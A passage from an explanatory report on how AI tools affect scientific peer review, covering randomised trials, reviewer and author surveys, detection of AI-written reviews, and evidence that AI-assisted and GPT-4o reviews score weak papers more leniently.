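The researchers assigned the advice at random, so it very probably caused the extra revisions and longer discussions. The longer discussions may mean that authors and reviewers were more engaged, as Thakkar and colleagues suggest, but authors may also have written more because the reviews contained more points to answer.

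### Whether the revised reviews were more valid

Reviewers who revised after receiving advice added 80 words on average. Two AI researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews whose authors had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result applies to reviewers who followed the advice closely. Most reviewers did not follow it that closely. By the system's count, reviewers adopted about 18% of all suggestions.

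The two researchers judged clarity, specificity and usefulness to the paper's authors, but not whether the revised criticisms were true or important. Extra length might also have influenced their judgments, since padding alone raised the ratings of reviews at NeurIPS.

Thakkar and colleagues' examples show how much the revisions varied. One reviewer complained that a theorem relied on a strong assumption. After the system asked why this was a problem, the reviewer cited two earlier papers that did not need the assumption, which the authors could check, and suggested how to discuss it.

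Another reviewer had complained that a paper on image classification didn't cover tasks such as object detection. The system suggested asking how the method might be adapted to those tasks and what challenges would arise, and the reviewer pasted both questions word for word. This made the comment easier to answer, but the reviewer had added no judgment. Similar questions would fit many papers on image classification.

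In a third example, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, and the system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The advice made the review more valid by correcting an oversight, but the reviewer replaced the question with a request for another experiment.

Such corrections were rare because the system had to be certain, and able to quote the passage, before telling a reviewer that the paper already answered a question. Nearly all its advice concerned vagueness. On the bird paper, it might have asked the reviewer who wanted more datasets to name some. It would not have mentioned the unequal tuning, because the researchers had designed it to improve existing comments, not to add new ones.

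### What reviewers thought of the advice

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 people who had received this advice and interviewed nine of them. On a seven-point scale, average ratings were slightly above the midpoint for the advice's relevance (4.51) and for willingness to use such a tool again (4.49), but slightly below it for how constructive the advice was (3.88). Even the first two results would not remain statistically significant after a standard correction for the ten ratings the researchers tested.

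Of the 51 survey participants, 40 had considered revising their review and 29 (57%) had revised it. In the trial, 27% revised theirs, so the survey attracted people who were unusually receptive to the advice. Nineteen participants described their changes, which were most often added explanations or clearer wording. One reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions".

Several interviewees found the tool's comments generic, although it was meant to prevent generic comments. One called the advice "more like a checklist", and another wanted to know how to be more detailed, not just that they should be. A third had asked a paper's authors for an extra experiment and explained why, but the tool suggested also asking the authors why they hadn't done it. The same interviewees often said that the tool had made their comments clearer or easier to act on. One appreciated the reminder to criticise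 politely.

Chen and colleagues conclude that reviewers saw their job as judging a paper's novelty and rigour, so help with wording didn't seem very useful to them. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. These interviews are compatible with the trial's blind comparison, because the advice could make a review read better without helping with the part that reviewers find hardest.

### What authors think of AI feedback on their papers

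Authors' early opinions of AI feedback were favourable. In a study that first appeared in 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues sent 308 researchers GPT-4's comments on their own papers. As Thakkar and colleagues report, 57.4% found the comments helpful and 82.4% found them more useful than those of at least some human reviewers. The second comparison is easy to pass, since most researchers have had a bad review. The participants were also volunteers judging feedback on their own work, and nobody measured whether their papers improved.

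Liang's team also noticed that GPT-4 often repeated certain suggestions, such as testing on more datasets, and had trouble criticising a method in depth. A later system that divided the work among several models reduced the share of generic comments from 60% with GPT-4 to 29%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

The largest use of AI reviewers so far was at AAAI-26, another AI conference. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), whose own offline comparison strongly favours AI reviews, reports that the conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) notes that authors surveyed by the organisers preferred the AI reviews in more categories than the human ones, but named weak judgment of the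 big picture, nitpicking and excessive length as the AI reviews' main faults.

These complaints are nearly the opposite of flattery, and they resemble what the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study said about excessive demands. A reviewer that raises every small problem can still miss the one that matters, so a long list of criticisms of the bird paper might make the unequal tuning hard to notice or leave it out.

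Li also points out that the AAAI authors didn't have to answer the AI reviews. An author can skim a list of thirty points and use the best five, but replying to every point, as a journal might require, would take days. Ratings of optional feedback may therefore overstate how welcome it would be in formal review. In a journal study that Li cites, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, which are easy for a model to produce.

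In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered authors pre-submission feedback on their papers from a system based on Google's Gemini models. ICML says in a retrospective that such feedback let authors repair gaps in their theory and run new experiments before experts saw the work. These authors have good reason to want frank criticism, because reviewers may find any flaw the system misses, but they could still be poor judges of whether it missed one.

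Researchers can measure how authors respond to AI feedback as well as ask for their opinion of it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which researchers sent AI feedback on more than 31,000 preprints, which are papers made public before peer review. Authors who received the feedback used language models more in their later papers, so it changed what they did, but greater use of AI isn't evidence that the advice was sound.

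### How many reviews models write

Many reviewers now use models outside any official programme, but estimates of how many depend on the method. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* found signs of substantial AI editing in 27% of ICLR 2025 reviews, almost double the previous year's share. It also found such signs in up to 49% of the summaries in which meta-reviewers recommend a decision.

EditLens, detection software from Pangram Labs, classified 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares it with a second detector on the reviews of about 600 papers from the same conference. EditLens classified 24% of these reviews as AI-generated, 32% as human reviews refined with AI and 44% as human. The second detector's figures were 5%, 61% and 34%. Both detectors classified more than half of the reviews as involving AI, but their figures for fully AI-generated reviews differ almost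 fivefold, and the true figures are unknown.

*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) notes that in many reviews, a person probably makes the scientific judgments and a model only polishes the text. Such a review may sound like a model wrote it even though the reviewer alone chose the score, so a lenient score would not show that the model was lenient.

### Leniency in assisted and fully generated reviews

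*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* also contains the largest study of how AI use relates to scores. It covers more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025 and from ICML in 2025. To detect AI use, the researchers treated each text as a mixture of human and model writing:

probability of a sentence = (1 − α) × P + α × Q

Here P is the sentence's probability given the word frequencies of human text, and Q is its probability given those of model text. The method finds the α that best fits the whole review. The researchers counted a review as AI-assisted if its α exceeded 0.15. The word frequencies came from abstracts of computer science papers, which differ from reviews in style, so the method probably misclassifies some reviews.

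The researchers looked at 10,945 ICLR papers that had received at least one human review and one AI-assisted review, and subtracted each paper's average human score from its average AI-assisted score. They compared scores within each paper because comparing different papers would be misleading if weak papers attracted more AI-assisted reviews. They also had GPT-4o write complete reviews of several hundred 2025 papers, without telling it to be lenient or harsh.

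| Average difference from human scores (ten-point scale) | Papers without detected AI text | Papers with detected AI text |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted reviews | +0.24 | +0.34 |
| GPT-4o reviews, accepted and rejected papers | +1.62 | +2.25 |
| GPT-4o reviews, accepted papers only | +0.71 | +0.67 |

GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7, whatever its quality, so it looks very lenient on weak papers and much less so on strong ones. The AI-assisted reviews showed a milder form of this pattern, scoring papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did when another human reviewer had given the paper 3 or less. The gap almost disappeared for better papers.

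Reviewers who use a model evidently don't just copy its score. They may lower the score, ask the model to be stricter, or use the model only to write up an opinion they have already formed.

Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. People who are short of time or less sure of the subject may be more likely to use a model and also more reluctant to give a low score, in which case AI use would not be the cause of their leniency. The scores were also collected after the authors' rebuttals, when some reviewers had already seen each other's opinions and changed their own. The researchers argue that this would probably shrink the difference in scores, since reviewers tend to move towards consensus.

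*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that AI-assisted reviews also improved borderline papers' chances of acceptance. Among ICLR papers with similar scores, those with AI-assisted summaries by meta-reviewers had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. But when GPT-4o read the reviews of 230 papers and made the decision, it accepted only 19% of them, while the conference had accepted 47%. The same model was too lenient as a reviewer and too harsh as a meta-reviewer, which is hard to explain as a general tendency to please and suggests that the task and the wording of the scale matter a great deal. The results also suggest that meta-reviewers weren't simply following the model's recommendation.

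### A randomised test of AI policies

Only an experiment can separate the effect of AI from the habits of the people who use it, and ICML 2026 came close to running one. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the conference, which had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, randomly assigned some of them either to a policy that banned reviewers from using language models or to one that allowed limited assistance.

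The policy had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or which papers the conference accepted. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* had warned that ICML's policies could let in more weak papers written with AI, because AI-assisted reviewers are more lenient. The near-zero effect on decisions gives no sign of a large increase in such papers.

However, the experiment compared policies, and many reviewers didn't follow them. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one prohibited use. The two groups therefore differed less in their use of AI than they would have if everyone had followed the rules.

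The result also contradicts the observational study less than it first seems to. If AI assistance raised a score by 0.24 points on ICLR's scale, and the permissive policy increased the share of reviewers using it by 30 percentage points, average scores would rise by only about 0.07 points, which could easily be described as near zero. The experiment is good evidence that allowing limited assistance did little harm to scores at ICML. It is much weaker evidence about reviews that a model writes from start to finish, which neither policy allowed.
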